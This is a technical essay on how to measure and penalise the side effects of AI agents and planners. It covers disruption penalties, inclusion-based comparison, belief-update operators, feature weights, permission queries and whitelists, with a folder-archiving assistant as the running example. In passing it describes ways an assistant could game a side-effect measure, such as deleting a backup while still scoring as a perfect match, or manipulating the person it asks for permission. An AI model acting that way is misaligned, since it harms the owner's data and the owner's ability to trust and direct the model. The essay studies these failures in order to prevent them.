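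Reducing side effects did not reliably reduce harm to other agents. In the wildlife problem, the truck's oil blocked all three of the animals' goals under both plans. In floortile-a, side effects fell from 6 to 2, but the number of other agents' goals that the plan blocked rose from 0 to 1. Results were better elsewhere, including in storage-c, where blocked goals fell from 2 to 0. Klassen and McIlraith cautioned that the modest improvements might be anecdotal.

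### Disruption against cost

Because ordinary actions are free in this compilation, the planner will accept a detour of any length to avoid a single side effect. Pozanco, Morales and colleagues (2026), in *Planning with Minimal Disruption*, put the cost of the actions back. They define the *disruption* of a plan as the number of features on which its end state differs from the initial state, and look for the plan that minimises

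cost of the actions + ω × disruption,

where ω is a weight that the user chooses.

Unlike side effects, disruption includes the changes that the goal requires. Every plan that reaches the goal makes those same changes, so its disruption equals its number of side effects plus the number of goal features that were false at the start. In the folder example, this adds 1 to every score, so the order stays the same.

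The first example is a delivery problem with three places, A, B and C. The truck and a green package start at C, and a blue package starts at B. The green package has to go to A and the blue one to C. The truck can bring the blue package from B to C, then take the green one to A and end there. Or it can take the green package to A, collect the blue one from B and end at C, where it started. Both plans use the same number of actions, and no shorter plan exists.

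| | Truck ends at A | Truck ends at C |
|---|---|---|
| Facts no longer true | 3 | 2 |
| Facts newly true | 3 | 2 |
| Disruption | 6 | 4 |

An ordinary planner ranks the two plans equally, but with any positive ω the second ranks higher, which is useful if C is the truck's depot. (Each moved object counts twice, once for the place it left and once for the place it reached.) A user could get the same result by adding "the truck is at C" to the goal. But in a large task, nobody can say in advance which facts the plan can preserve, and requiring too many would make the task unsolvable. Minimising disruption avoids this problem because it never rules out a plan.

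### Net changes and running totals

Pozanco and colleagues offer two ways to compute disruption. Their exact version, which they call *lazy*, resembles Klassen and McIlraith's compilation. It checks every feature after the agent has reached the goal and adds a penalty of ω for each one that has changed. Because the penalties are added only at the end, the planner may have to backtrack many times to find the best plan.

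The approximate version, *eager*, needs no checking phase. It gives each action a penalty in advance, adding ω for every feature that the action sets to a value different from the initial one. These penalties guide the planner at every step, but they add up changes as they happen, so the total can exceed the net change at the end.

They show the gap between the net change and the approximate count in a small task with four features, A, B, C and D. At the start, only A and B are true. The first action makes A and B false and C true. The second makes B and D true, and also has "make A false" as an effect, although A is already false. The net change is 3, because A ends up false and C and D end up true. With ω = 1, the approximate version counts 3 changes for the first action and 2 for the second, a total of 5, because it counts A twice and still counts B after the second action restores it.

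For temporary changes, Klassen and McIlraith proposed a variant that adds up the distance from the initial state after every step. It gives a third figure for the same plan.

| Method | First action | Second action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the end state only (exact) | | A, C, D | 3 |
| Charge each action (approximate) | A, B, C | A, D | 5 |
| Compare the state after every step | A, B, C | A, C, D | 6 |

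These methods give an agent different incentives to undo its changes. Suppose the assistant has to break link 1 to move the folder and could repair it afterwards. If only the end state counts, the repair removes a penalty of ω, so the planner will include it whenever the repair itself adds less than ω to the total. If each action is penalized when it happens, the repair doesn't remove the penalty for breaking the link, so the planner will leave it broken. If every state along the way counts, an early repair reduces the penalty more than a late one.

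The approximate version therefore has a serious drawback for an agent that works on other people's files, but it always counts temporary changes. Under the exact version, an assistant that opened a private folder to everyone for an hour and then restored the access list would receive no penalty.

### Results on 1,847 tasks

Pozanco and colleagues tested both versions on 1,847 standard planning tasks from 66 domains, allowing half an hour per task. Without the disruption term, the planner solved 948. With ω = 1, it solved 893 using the approximate version and 123 using the exact one. On the 123 tasks that every version solved, the approximate version took about as long as ordinary planning, while the exact version could take from ten to 100,000 times as long.

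They then compared the disruption of the resulting plans with that of the ordinary plans for the same tasks.

| Version | ω | Tasks compared | Disruption lower | Disruption higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate | 0.001 | 869 | 109 | 7 |
| Approximate | 1 | 867 | 120 | 11 |
| Approximate | 1,000 | 828 | 154 | 11 |
| Exact | 0.001 | 138 | 14 | 0 |
| Exact | 1 | 123 | 43 | 0 |
| Exact | 1,000 | 123 | 46 | 0 |

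The approximate version sometimes made disruption worse, because it was minimising the running total. The exact version never made it worse, and at ω = 1 it lowered disruption in 35% of tasks, compared with 14% for the approximate version. However, the two figures come from different sets of tasks. Two of the 66 domains also supply 65 of the 123 tasks that the exact version solved, so its 35% is weak evidence about planning in general.

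In most tasks, the ordinary plan was no more disruptive than the one that took disruption into account. This may be partly because of how people write planning problems. Klassen and McIlraith observe that designers usually build a domain by hand for specific tasks, often without the symbols needed to represent many side effects. A planner can't try to avoid a change that none of its features represent. An office drive also offers far more opportunities for unnecessary changes than these benchmarks do.

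Where the plans differed, reducing disruption sometimes raised the plan's cost. In one task from the satellite domain, the ordinary plan cost 9 and changed 8 features. With ω = 1,000, the exact version found a plan that cost 12 and changed only 3. The second plan has the lower total whenever ω is above 0.6, because it makes five fewer changes for three extra units of cost. Some other settings reduced disruption in this task without raising the cost.

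Improving the planner does not make the measure a better guide to harm. In the nearly full archive, if breaking the three links and deleting the backup have equal plan costs, the exact version selects the plan that deletes the backup at every positive ω. The approximate version does too if neither plan makes temporary changes. Pozanco and colleagues treated all features equally and left letting users weight them to future work. Dalal had listed the same extension in 1988, for beliefs that people give up more easily than others, and noted that it would relax the principle of fairness.

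## Comparing sets of changes by inclusion

Counting treats every change as interchangeable with every other, but the *inclusion comparison* does not. It ranks two outcomes only when one has all the faults of the other and at least one more. An outcome o is closer to the reference state r than an outcome p only if

D(o, r) ⊂ D(p, r),

where ⊂ means "is a proper subset of". Y's change set, {backup}, is a proper subset of Z's, {backup, link 1}, so Y is closer to intent than Z. X's change set, {link 1, link 2, link 3}, neither contains the other two nor lies inside them, so inclusion cannot compare X with Y or Z.

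On these three outcomes the comparison passes the gaming test, because the only ranking it gives is correct. An assistant that avoids every outcome for which a closer one is available will reject Z, but the comparison gives it no reason to prefer X to Y, so it may still delete the backup.

The rankings that inclusion does give are hard to dispute. Suppose each feature has a positive weight for how much its change matters, and an outcome's score is the sum of the weights in its change set. Y scores lower than Z under any weights, because Z's change set has the same backup plus a link. Which of X and Y scores lower depends on whether the backup or link 1 is given a heavy weight. The same argument works for any two outcomes, so one is closer by inclusion exactly when every choice of positive weights ranks it closer.

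This agreement covers only people who regard every change as a loss and add up the losses. Suppose the assistant deletes the backup and then writes in the calendar entry that the deleted copy stays in the trash until Friday. The change set is now {backup, calendar entry}, which contains Y's change set, so inclusion ranks the silent deletion closer to intent. The owner would much prefer the note, so the comparison is gameable once the assistant has this option.

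### Winslett's definition and its relatives

Winslett used inclusion to define what an action does to the world. The definition starts from a state M, the facts S that the action makes true, and some *protected* sentences that hold in every state, such as "no two objects are in the same place". A state M′ is a possible result if

1. S and the protected sentences are true in M′, and
2. no other state that meets the first condition differs from M on a proper subset of the features on which M′ does.

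Winslett's update operator, like other update methods, treats each possible starting state separately. In *Representation Results for Belief Update in Closed Fragments of Propositional Logic*, Creignou, Haret and colleagues (2026) note that the operator satisfies postulates U1 to U8 but not U9, which makes any two states comparable.

The second condition is that no other state is closer than M′, which is weaker than requiring M′ to be at least as close as every other state. The two requirements select the same states when distance is a count, but they can select different states when changes are compared by inclusion. The formula for Winslett's operator in *Dependence in Propositional Logic* (Fang, Wan and colleagues, 2018) uses the stronger requirement. A literal implementation would return no result whenever two or more incomparable states were nearest. *Compositional Belief Update* calls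 the comparison by inclusion the Hamming distance, which can mislead because that name normally means the count.

Inclusion and counting can agree on the nearest state but order the rest differently. In an example from Creignou and colleagues, a home assistant tracks whether the temperature is above 15 degrees, whether the Wi-Fi is on after 21:00 and whether the family is online then. Suppose the house is warm, the Wi-Fi is off and nobody is online, and the new rule is that the Wi-Fi is on exactly when the family is online. Four states fit the rule, and their change sets are the empty set, {temperature}, {Wi-Fi, family} and all three features. Counting orders them 0, 1, 2, 3. Inclusion also puts the empty set first and the full set last, but it leaves {temperature} and {Wi-Fi, family} unranked because neither contains the other.

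Satoh's operator for belief revision also uses inclusion. *Belief Base Revision as a Binary Operation on Implicant Sets* (Schwind, 2012) groups it with Dalal's, because both start from the set of features on which two states differ. Satoh's operator minimises that set by inclusion and Dalal's by size. Suppose a clerk believes that the backup exists and that links 1 and 2 work, then learns that either the backup is gone or both links are dead. Under Dalal's operator, the clerk concludes that only the backup is gone. Under Satoh's, the clerk is left with two possibilities, one in which only the backup is gone and one in which only the links are dead.

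Borgida's operator, from 1985, keeps the old possibilities that fit the new information, if there are any. Otherwise it moves each old possibility separately to its nearest states, as Winslett's does. Satoh's operator compares all pairs of old and new states and keeps only the smallest change sets overall. The two differ when, for example, the clerk believes that the backup exists and that links 1 and 2 either both work or are both dead, and a reliable report then says that there is no backup and that link 2 works. With Satoh's operator, the clerk concludes that link 1 works too. Borgida's leaves the clerk unsure whether link 1 works, despite good evidence that it does. When the starting state is fully known, all three operators give the same result, so the choice between them doesn't affect the folder example.

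### A television comes off its duct

In Winslett's living-room example, Aunt Agatha sends a robot called Tyro to move things in a room with two ventilation ducts. The television starts on duct 1 and the bird cage on duct 2, with the magazine and the newspaper on the floor. Protected sentences state that every object is on the floor or on a duct, that a duct holds at most one object, that an object on a duct blocks it, and that the room is stuffy exactly when both ducts are blocked. So at the start both ducts are blocked and the room is stuffy.

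Agatha asks Tyro to put the television on the floor. She would expect duct 1 to be clear afterwards, the room to be fresh and everything else to be where it was. Winslett's definition allows this result and five others. Each pairing of an object with a place is one feature, so moving an object changes two features. All six results include the two changes from moving the television, and the table lists their other changes.

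| What else moves | Further changed facts | Total changed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Duct 1 blocked; room stuffy | 4 |
| Newspaper to duct 1 | Newspaper on floor; newspaper on duct 1 | 4 |
| Magazine to duct 1 | Magazine on floor; magazine on duct 1 | 4 |
| Cage to duct 1 | Cage on duct 2; cage on duct 1; duct 2 blocked; room stuffy | 6 |
| Cage to duct 1, newspaper to duct 2 | Two facts about the cage; two about the newspaper | 6 |
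| Cage to duct 1, magazine to duct 2 | Two facts about the cage; two about the magazine | 6 |

The extra results appear because "blocked" and "stuffy" are treated like any other feature. If nothing else moves, duct 1 stops being blocked and the room stops being stuffy. If the newspaper moves to duct 1, the duct stays blocked and the room stays stuffy, but the newspaper's location changes. Each set includes a change that the other lacks, so neither contains the other and both states are minimal. Without the features for blockage and stuffiness, the result Agatha expects would change only the television's two facts. Every other change set would contain those two, so only her result would be minimal.

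The protected sentences allow 13 states with the television on the floor. Comparing changes by inclusion rules out the seven in which the cage is on the floor and keeps the six in which it is on a duct. In one of the excluded states, the cage is on the floor and both ducts are clear. Reaching that state changes seven facts, including all four that change in Agatha's expected result.

Counting the changed facts eliminates the three results in which the cage moves, because they change six facts instead of four. It leaves a three-way tie between the expected result and the two in which some paper has moved to the duct. Winslett pointed out that moving paper isn't absurd in itself, since ducts that draw air in strongly could suck a newspaper onto the gap. The protected sentences don't rule this out, or make a change of place matter more than a change in stuffiness. Adding a rule that ranks changes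 of place as more important leaves only the expected result.

Counting can also remove a result that should be kept. In another of Winslett's examples, the newspaper starts on duct 2, the television and the cage are on the floor, and the room is fresh. Tyro moves the television to duct 1. Either the newspaper stays and the room becomes stuffy, which changes four facts, or the newspaper comes off duct 2 and the room stays fresh, which changes six. Winslett considered both results reasonable. Inclusion keeps both, while counting keeps only the first.

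The six results are a problem if they serve as reference states for an agent. Tyro could move the cage from one duct to the other for no reason and still match a reference state exactly. The same problem arises with the nearly full archive, where counting changes made Y the only reference state and inclusion admits both X and Y. X, the less harmful outcome, no longer counts as a departure from intent, but Y, which deletes the backup, still scores as a perfect match.

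The uncertainty also grows with each instruction, because each step starts from all the states that the previous step left open. With the magazine gone and everything else on the floor, Agatha asks for the television to go on either duct, then on duct 1, then off duct 1. According to Winslett, the objects could be nearly anywhere by the end.

### The gun that unloads itself

The best-known failure of minimal change in logic has the same cause. In Hanks and McDermott's Yale shooting problem, a person is alive, and someone loads a gun, waits and shoots. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues explain why minimising change does not yield the obvious prediction that the person dies. In one history the gun stays loaded and the person dies, so the only departure from the default of no change is that "alive" becomes false during the shooting. In another the gun unloads itself during the wait and the person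 survives, so the only departure is that "loaded" becomes false during the wait. Neither set of departures contains the other, and counting departures would not help, since each set has one member.

Yoav Shoham proposed preferring the history in which changes happen as late as possible. This gives the right answer for the gun but fails on other examples. Researchers gradually replaced minimisation with rules about which action can change which feature. According to Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues, the present consensus is to remove histories with changes that no action caused, rather than look for the history with the fewest changes. They also describe a similar remedy in planning languages for facts like stuffiness. A program first works out the basic features, such as where the objects are, then derives the others from them. In Agatha's room, this leaves no reason for the newspaper to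 move.

These remedies help predict what an action does, and so help construct a reference state, but they don't determine whether X is closer to that state than Y. Even if we know for certain from the logs that the assistant broke three links in one run and deleted the backup in another, the two change sets are still incomparable.

### How rarely two outcomes are comparable

Of the 63 other outcomes in which the folder is archived, inclusion can compare Y with 32 and X with only 14. As the vocabulary grows, comparable pairs become rare. Take two change sets A and B over n features, each drawn at random so that every feature is in or out with equal chance. A lies inside B if no feature is in A but outside B. For each feature, that excludes one of four equally likely cases, so the chance is (3/4)ⁿ. The chance that B lies inside A is the same. Adding the two counts the case of identical sets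 twice, so the chance that either contains the other is

2(3/4)ⁿ − (1/2)ⁿ.

This is about 26% for the seven features of the folder example, 11% for 10 features and 0.6% for 20.

Random sets of this kind contain half the features, far more than a competent assistant would change. But small change sets in a large vocabulary are no easier to compare. Suppose one outcome changes two features out of 1,000 and another changes three, all chosen at random. There are 499,500 possible pairs of features, and only three of them lie inside the larger set, so the chance that inclusion can compare the outcomes is 1 in 166,500.

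The outcomes an agent chooses between are not random. Two plans for archiving a folder probably share most of their steps, and one may be the other plus a careless extra command, as Z is Y plus a broken link. Inclusion detects such needless damage in a vocabulary of any size. It is much less useful when the agent must choose between methods that each have their own side effects.

### Choosing between incomparable outcomes

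Treating incomparable outcomes as equally good leads to a contradiction. In the folder example, X is incomparable with both Y and Z, so X would be as good as each of them. Y and Z would then have to be equally good, but Y is closer than Z.

Ranking in rounds avoids the contradiction. Every outcome that no other outcome beats gets rank 1. The scorer sets those aside, gives rank 2 to the outcomes that are now unbeaten, and continues until none are left. X and Y get rank 1 and Z gets rank 2. But the ranks depend on which other outcomes were possible. If the assistant could also have broken link 1 alone, that outcome would beat X and Z but not Y. X would then fall to rank 2 while Y stayed at rank 1, so the deleted backup would rank ahead of the three broken links.

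A second measure can settle the cases that inclusion leaves open. Counting the changes ranks Y ahead of X, which repeats the original error. Weighting them can give the right answer, but someone has to supply the weights. With either measure, inclusion adds nothing to the final ranking, because the count and every set of positive weights already agree with it whenever one set of changes contains the other.

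The scorer can also leave the outcomes unranked and let the user choose. The assistant discards Z and asks whether the owner would rather lose the backup or three links, which the owner can answer at once. Because outcomes are compared by inclusion, the owner isn't asked pointless questions, such as whether they want a broken link as well as a lost backup. But the list of remaining outcomes may be long. With the six features outside the goal, up to 20 outcomes can be mutually incomparable, and with 20 features, up to 184,756 can be. An assistant that can't reach the user could refuse to act while more than one outcome remains on the list, but then the folder stays where it is.

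### Instructions with "or"

Suppose neither the book nor the magazine is on the floor, and a robot is told to put at least one of them there. Three states satisfy the order, with change sets {book}, {magazine} and {book, magazine}. The third set contains each of the others, so it is not minimal under inclusion, and "the book or the magazine" is interpreted as exactly one of them. Counting the changes gives the same result, since the third set has two members and the others have one.

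A different problem arises when one half of the instruction is already true, because the nearest state is then the present one and nothing changes. *Compositional Belief Update* borrows an example in which an agent believes that a coin shows heads, and somebody tosses it where the agent can't see. The toss makes "heads or tails" true, but that was true already, so under postulate U2 the agent still believes that the coin shows heads. Doherty, Łukaszewicz and Madalinska-Bugaj, in *The PMA and Relativizing Change for Action Update*, object that this makes an unpredictable action predictable.

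In *Propositional belief base update and minimal change*, Herzig and Rifi (1999) compared the strength and computational complexity of ten update operations from the literature, then checked them against Katsuno and Mendelzon's postulates. Most of the operations violated most of the postulates, but Herzig and Rifi argued that all but one of the violated postulates were undesirable. According to *Compositional Belief Update*, they rejected U2, U5 and U6 and considered U7 unimportant, which leaves U1, U3, U4 and U8.

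They also tested whether each operation turns "or" into "exactly one", and argued that it should not. They then tested how the operations handle general laws, such as the one about blocked ducts. After these tests, they judged only two of the ten operations satisfactory.

Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues trace the trouble with "or" to postulate U5, which requires that if a state can result from making A true, and B is also true in that state, then the state can also result from making A and B true together. Doherty and colleagues give a counterexample in which a book is on a table and a magazine is not. Let A be "the book is off the table or the magazine is on it". If "or" allows both, one possible result has the book off and the magazine on. Let B be "the book or the magazine is on the table", which is true in that result. Together, A and B are equivalent to "the magazine is on the table",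 and making that true should not remove the book. An operator that reads "or" inclusively therefore cannot satisfy U5.

The objection is stronger for predictions than for instructions. Someone who hears that the book or the magazine fell cannot rule out that both did. But a user who asks an assistant to book the Monday flight or the Tuesday flight does not want both, so the minimal reading is right. If the instruction is "email or phone the client", doing both is harmless, yet under inclusion the second message would count as a departure from intent.

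Doherty and colleagues repair the method by exempting the features that the instruction mentions. These may take any values that make the instruction true, while all other features must stay as they were. A feature counts as mentioned only if its value can affect whether the instruction is true. For example, "archived, or archived and backed up" means the same as "archived", so the backup status must stay the same. Doherty and colleagues report that Winslett had considered a similar policy and rejected it because it does not represent minimal change.

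According to Fang and colleagues, Herzig and Rifi's own operator is equivalent to this one. Herzig, Lang and Marquis (2013), in *Propositional update operators based on formula/literal dependence*, later narrowed the exemption so that a mentioned feature may change only in the direction that helps make the instruction true. *Compositional Belief Update* instead splits the instruction at "or", carries out each half with minimal change and accepts either result.

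The differences affect which final states each method accepts on the shared drive. Suppose the user says "make sure the folder is archived or backed up", and the folder starts outside the archive. The table shows the final states each method accepts if the folder already has a backup and if it doesn't.

| Method | No backup at the start | Backup at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Archive only, or backup only | Backup only |
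| Splitting at "or" | Archive only, or backup only | Backup only, or both |
| Exemption in the helpful direction | Archive only, backup only, or both | Backup only, or both |
| Exemption for every mentioned feature | Archive only, backup only, or both | Archive only, backup only, or both |

With a backup at the start, the full exemption accepts "archive only", so an assistant could reach outcome Y by archiving the folder and deleting its only backup, and still match a reference state exactly. Fang and colleagues report that Herzig, Lang and Marquis criticised the earlier operator for forgetting too much of what was true before. Here, the operator doesn't require the backup to be kept, while the other three methods all preserve it.

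## Weighting and ranking features

The folder's owner can say at once that the backup matters more than three links. To use that answer in a score, one gives each feature f a positive number w(f), its weight, and adds up the weights of the features that changed:

score(o, r) = the sum of w(f) over all f in D(o, r).

If every weight is 1, this *weighted measure* equals the count. If the backup has weight 10 and each link has weight 1, X scores 3, Y scores 10 and Z scores 11. The owner would rank them in the same order, so the measure passes the gaming test on these outcomes.

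The backup's weight doesn't have to be exactly 10. If each link stays at 1, the order changes only at 2 and at 3.

| Weight of the backup | X | Y | Z | Order, closest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | Y, Z, X |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | Y, then X and Z tied |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | X and Y tied, then Z |
| 10 | 3 | 10 | 11 | X, Y, Z |

X and Y tie at a weight of 3. Any higher weight ranks them correctly, so a rough estimate is enough here. But the weight also determines how many dead links are as bad as losing the backup. At 10 to 1, the number is ten, so if the assistant had to choose between breaking 12 links and deleting the backup, it would delete the backup.

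### Ranks in place of numbers

Some owners would refuse to trade the backup for any number of links. A *priority ordering* sorts the features into ranks and compares two outcomes one rank at a time, starting from the top. At the first rank where the numbers of changes differ, the outcome with fewer changes is closer, regardless of the lower ranks.

Suppose the backup ranks highest, the access list ranks second, and the three links and the calendar entry share the lowest rank. X is closest because it changes nothing in the top rank. Y and Z each make one change in the top rank and none in the middle, but Y is closer than Z because it changes nothing in the bottom rank.

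Any priority ordering of this kind can be turned into a weighted measure. Give each feature in the bottom rank a weight of 1, and give each feature in a higher rank one more than the total weight of everything below it. The four bottom features add up to 4, so the access list gets 5. That brings the total to 9, so the backup gets 10. In general, if the ranks from the bottom up contain n₁, n₂, n₃ and so on features, the weight in rank k is

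w_k = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) … (n_{k−1} + 1).

Suppose two outcomes have the same number of changes in every rank above k, but the first has fewer in rank k. Its changes in rank k therefore weigh at least w_k less. All the features below rank k together weigh only w_k − 1, so the first outcome has the lower score even if all of them changed in that outcome.

These weights depend on how many features each rank contains. If the folder gained six more links, the bottom rank would weigh 10 in total, and the backup would need a weight of 22 to still outweigh the lower ranks combined. A program that compares rank by rank doesn't have to recalculate anything.

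In the living-room example, ranking changes of location above changes in blockage and stuffiness leaves only the expected result, because something besides the television moves in each of the other five states. With the same ranking, Winslett narrows the outcome of the later series of three requests to two possible states, one with the television on the floor and one with it on the other duct. But when moving the television either makes the room stuffy or dislodges the newspaper, both results are reasonable, and the ranking removes the second.

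The same rigidity can be a fault in an agent. If a colleague needs a minute to repair each link, 1,000 dead links take almost 17 hours, and many owners would rather lose the backup. A priority ordering would still protect the backup. Such an ordering suits changes that nothing could make up for, such as publishing a confidential file.

A designer can also rank the task and the avoidance of side effects by priority. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, describe their own method, which puts the task first but allows a fixed amount of *slack* in how well it is done. The agent first works out how well it could do the task if it ignored side effects. It then looks for the plan with the smallest side-effect penalty among those that fall short of this by no more than the slack.

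Suppose the archive is nearly full and the assistant has three ways to make room. Deleting the backup takes 1 minute, renaming a file takes 5 minutes and breaks link 1, and compressing the files takes 30 minutes and has no side effects. With less than 4 minutes of slack, the assistant deletes the backup. With at least 4 but less than 29, it renames the file, and with 29 or more, it compresses the files. Saisubramanian and colleagues warn that their method is unsuitable for safety-critical side effects because it still puts the task first.

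### A ranking that only breaks ties

In belief revision, *Parametrised Difference Revision* (Peppas and Williams, 2018) generalises Dalal's operator by adding a ranking of features. Its operators first compare states by the number of changed features, as Dalal's does, and use the ranking only to break ties.

The paper's example is a circuit with two adders and a multiplier, all believed to work until someone observes a malfunction. Dalal's operator yields the belief that exactly one of the three parts is faulty, but doesn't identify which. If multipliers are also known to be less reliable than adders, the new operator identifies the multiplier as the faulty part.

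For scoring an agent, this has the same main fault as counting. Y still comes first under every ranking of the features, because it has the fewest changes. Peppas and Williams point out that a single heavy feature can outweigh several light ones in the weighted measure, but never in their own operators. Researchers in belief merging (combining the beliefs of several sources) already used the weighted measure under the name weighted Hamming distance.

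Even the tie-breaking can go wrong for an agent, because when two change sets are the same size, the one with more of the lowest-ranked features counts as closer. If the links rank lowest, the calendar entry and access list in the middle, and the backup highest, then an outcome that breaks link 1 and deletes the backup counts as closer than one that changes the calendar entry and the access list, because only the first includes a lowest-ranked change. Weights of 0.9 for a link, 0.99 for each of the two middle features and 1 for the backup give the same result, with scores of 1.9 and 1.98.

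The operators were designed to reduce how much people have to specify, and they do this very well. In general, a revision operator needs a separate ranking of states for every consistent set of beliefs someone might hold. Peppas, Williams and Antoniou (2024) note in *Revision Operators with Compact Representations* that n features allow 2^(2ⁿ) − 1 such sets. For the seven features of the folder example, that means about 3.4 × 10³⁸ rankings. One ranking of the seven features replaces them all, and computing a revision remains in the same complexity class as for Dalal's operator.

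### When nobody knows the weights

A short proof confirms the link between inclusion and positive weights. For any two change sets A and B,

A is contained in B if and only if every choice of positive weights scores A no higher than B.

One direction works as it did for Y and Z, since B's score is A's score plus the weights of whatever else B contains.

For the other direction, suppose A is not contained in B. Then A has some feature f that B lacks. Give f a weight of |B| + 1, where |B| is the number of features in B, and give every other feature a weight of 1. B scores |B| and A scores at least |B| + 1, so A scores higher. Therefore, if A scores no higher than B under every choice of weights, A is contained in B.

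The weighted measure therefore reduces to inclusion when we know only that the weights are positive. Knowing more about the weights can let us rank more outcomes. For example, if the owner says only that the backup outweighs any single link, then one dead link is better than a lost backup, which inclusion alone could not establish. X and Y are still unranked, because the backup might weigh as much as two links or twenty.

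Rough ranges for the weights can be enough to rank two outcomes. Suppose outcome X changes three links and outcome Y changes the backup, and the owner weights each link between 0.5 and 1.5 and the backup between 5 and 50. X scores at most 4.5 and Y at least 5, so X is closer to the owner's intent whatever the exact weights are. In general, an assistant can leave out the changes that two outcomes share, then check whether the highest possible total for one is below the lowest possible total for the other. If the ranges overlap, it can ask the owner for more precise weights on the remaining features.

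### Two backups

Weighting features has the same problem as counting them when there are two identical backups. Suppose the penalty should be 1 for losing either backup but 10 for losing both. No weights can produce these penalties, because the single losses require a weight of 1 for each backup, which gives only 2 for losing both. Weights of 5 give the right total but make the penalty for losing one backup five times too large.

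Weights fail even if they only have to put outcomes in the right order. If breaking each link counts as 1, losing backup 1 is as bad as breaking link 1, and losing backup 2 is as bad as breaking link 2. Any sum of weights must then rate losing both backups the same as breaking both links, but losing both backups is five times worse. The operators of Peppas and colleagues have the same limitation, which is stated in one of their axioms: if changing the features in A is no harder than changing those in B, and changing p is no harder than changing q, then changing A and p together must be no harder than changing B and q together (provided q is not already in B).

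*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) describes a robot that faces a similar problem in a room with vases. Breaking a vase on a carpet is a mild side effect with a penalty of 5, and breaking one on a hard floor is severe, with a penalty of 10. Separate weights for "vase broken" and "floor bare" can't reproduce these penalties. A bare floor does no harm by itself, so its weight would have to be zero, and then a broken vase would carry the same penalty on both surfaces.

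A *set function* solves this by assigning a cost to each change set as a whole. It can assign a cost of 1 to losing either backup alone and 10 to losing both. It can also give a larger change set a lower cost than a smaller one, as when the assistant deletes the backup but leaves a note saying where to recover it. If further changes can never lower the cost, any ranking based on inclusion is still correct.

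But somebody has to supply all these penalties. A compromise is to keep a weight for each feature and add a term for each pair. Each lost backup then adds a penalty of 1, and losing both adds another 8.

| Features | Weights only | Weights and pairs | Full set function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 21 | 63 |
| 20 | 20 | 210 | 1,048,575 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 500,500 | about 10³⁰¹ |

Terms for pairs of features don't cover every case either. If any one of three backups is enough, the large loss occurs only when all three are gone, and capturing it requires a term for all three together. In practice, one would add such terms only for features that can clearly substitute for each other, such as copies of the same file.

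### Asking which features may change

Few users could write down weights for an office drive, so the assistant has to get them some other way. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, reduce the question to whether the agent may change each feature. Their agent sorts features into *free* ones, which it may change, *locked* ones, which it may not, and *unknown* ones. Free features have a weight of zero. Locked features take priority over the task, so the agent will leave the task undone rather than change one. It treats unknown features as locked until the user says whether it may change them.

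Asking about every unknown feature would be tedious, and most answers would make no difference. In one example, an agent has to reach a switch in a building with carpets, boxes and doors. It first plans as if everything were permitted, and the best route dirties a carpet. It then plans as if dirtying the carpet were forbidden, notes what the new route would change, and repeats the process until no new features turn up. One box and one door never appear in these plans, so the agent doesn't need to ask about them.

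If the agent may ask about only a few of the remaining features, it chooses the question with the smallest *maximum regret*, the most it could lose by not having asked a different question. In the example of the nearly full archive, suppose the assistant may ask about one feature. It can always spend 30 minutes compressing the files.

| Question | Worst case | Time taken | Time with the other question | Regret |
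|---|---|---|---|---|
| May I delete the backup? | No, but link 1 was free | 30 min | 5 min | 25 min |
| May I break link 1? | No, but the backup was free | 30 min | 1 min | 29 min |

The assistant asks about the backup. The owner says no, and the assistant compresses the files. A badly chosen question wastes time but does no damage, because the assistant never changes anything without permission.

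The method assumes that permission to change one feature does not depend on the others. Zhang and colleagues mention a user who lets interior doors stay open as long as the exterior doors are closed. With such conditions, the agent may have to plan for every relevant combination of values, which leads to the same combinatorial explosion as with set functions. The researchers suggest using a simpler, stricter rule instead, such as requiring the agent to close every door again.

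### Lists of permitted changes

A list can replace the questions. *Worrying about the Vase*, a 2018 online post by TurnTrout, proposes *whitelisting*, in which the designer allows a few kinds of change and the agent is penalized for all others. Listed changes get a weight of zero and everything else gets a positive weight. Each listed change has a direction, so the designer can allow the agent to repair a dead link without also allowing it to break a working one.

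An incomplete whitelist makes the agent miss opportunities but doesn't make it unsafe, whereas a list of forbidden changes allows anything its author forgot. TurnTrout tested whitelisting in 100 randomly generated grid worlds. At reasonable levels of sensor noise, the agent with a whitelist finished every one without a side effect, while an ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 vases. If many good plans require the same unlisted change, the agent can ask to have it added. TurnTrout adds that the agent should be indifferent to the answer, so that it has no reason to manipulate the person it asks.

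Zero weights need care where features interact. An owner with two backups might reasonably permit deleting backup 1, and later permit deleting backup 2. Both deletions are then on the list of permitted changes, so the assistant can delete both backups without a penalty. A safer entry would permit deleting a backup only while another one exists.

People also seem reluctant to commit in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond its task. Before starting, 35 of them set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. "Allow" amounts to a weight of zero and "never" to a lock, but "ask"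 supplies no weight. These 35 people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules.

The rules blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach than having people approve each action separately. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead, 133 did so because the participant approved them when asked. When the assistant asked about permanently deleting an old timesheet, 17 of 29 rule-writers agreed, compared with 12 of the 34 people who reviewed each action separately. This was a small simulation in which nobody had anything real to lose. Still, a list of fixed weights will not capture what people want if most of them answer "it depends", and a single rule for deletion treats an old timesheet and the only backup alike.

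People may also need to change their minds. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems, found that few systems in the research literature let users edit or revoke permissions they had granted, although most commercial agents do.

### Learning weights from behaviour and feedback

A program can try to predict the answers. For *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people which personal data they would let an assistant share in various situations, then trained a model to predict their decisions. The model was right 85.1% of the time overall, and 66.9% of the time when it had no record of a person's earlier choices. A record of one to four earlier queries raised the lower figure by 10.8%. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) suggests letting learned preferences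 fade over time and combining them with a few targeted questions at the start of a task.

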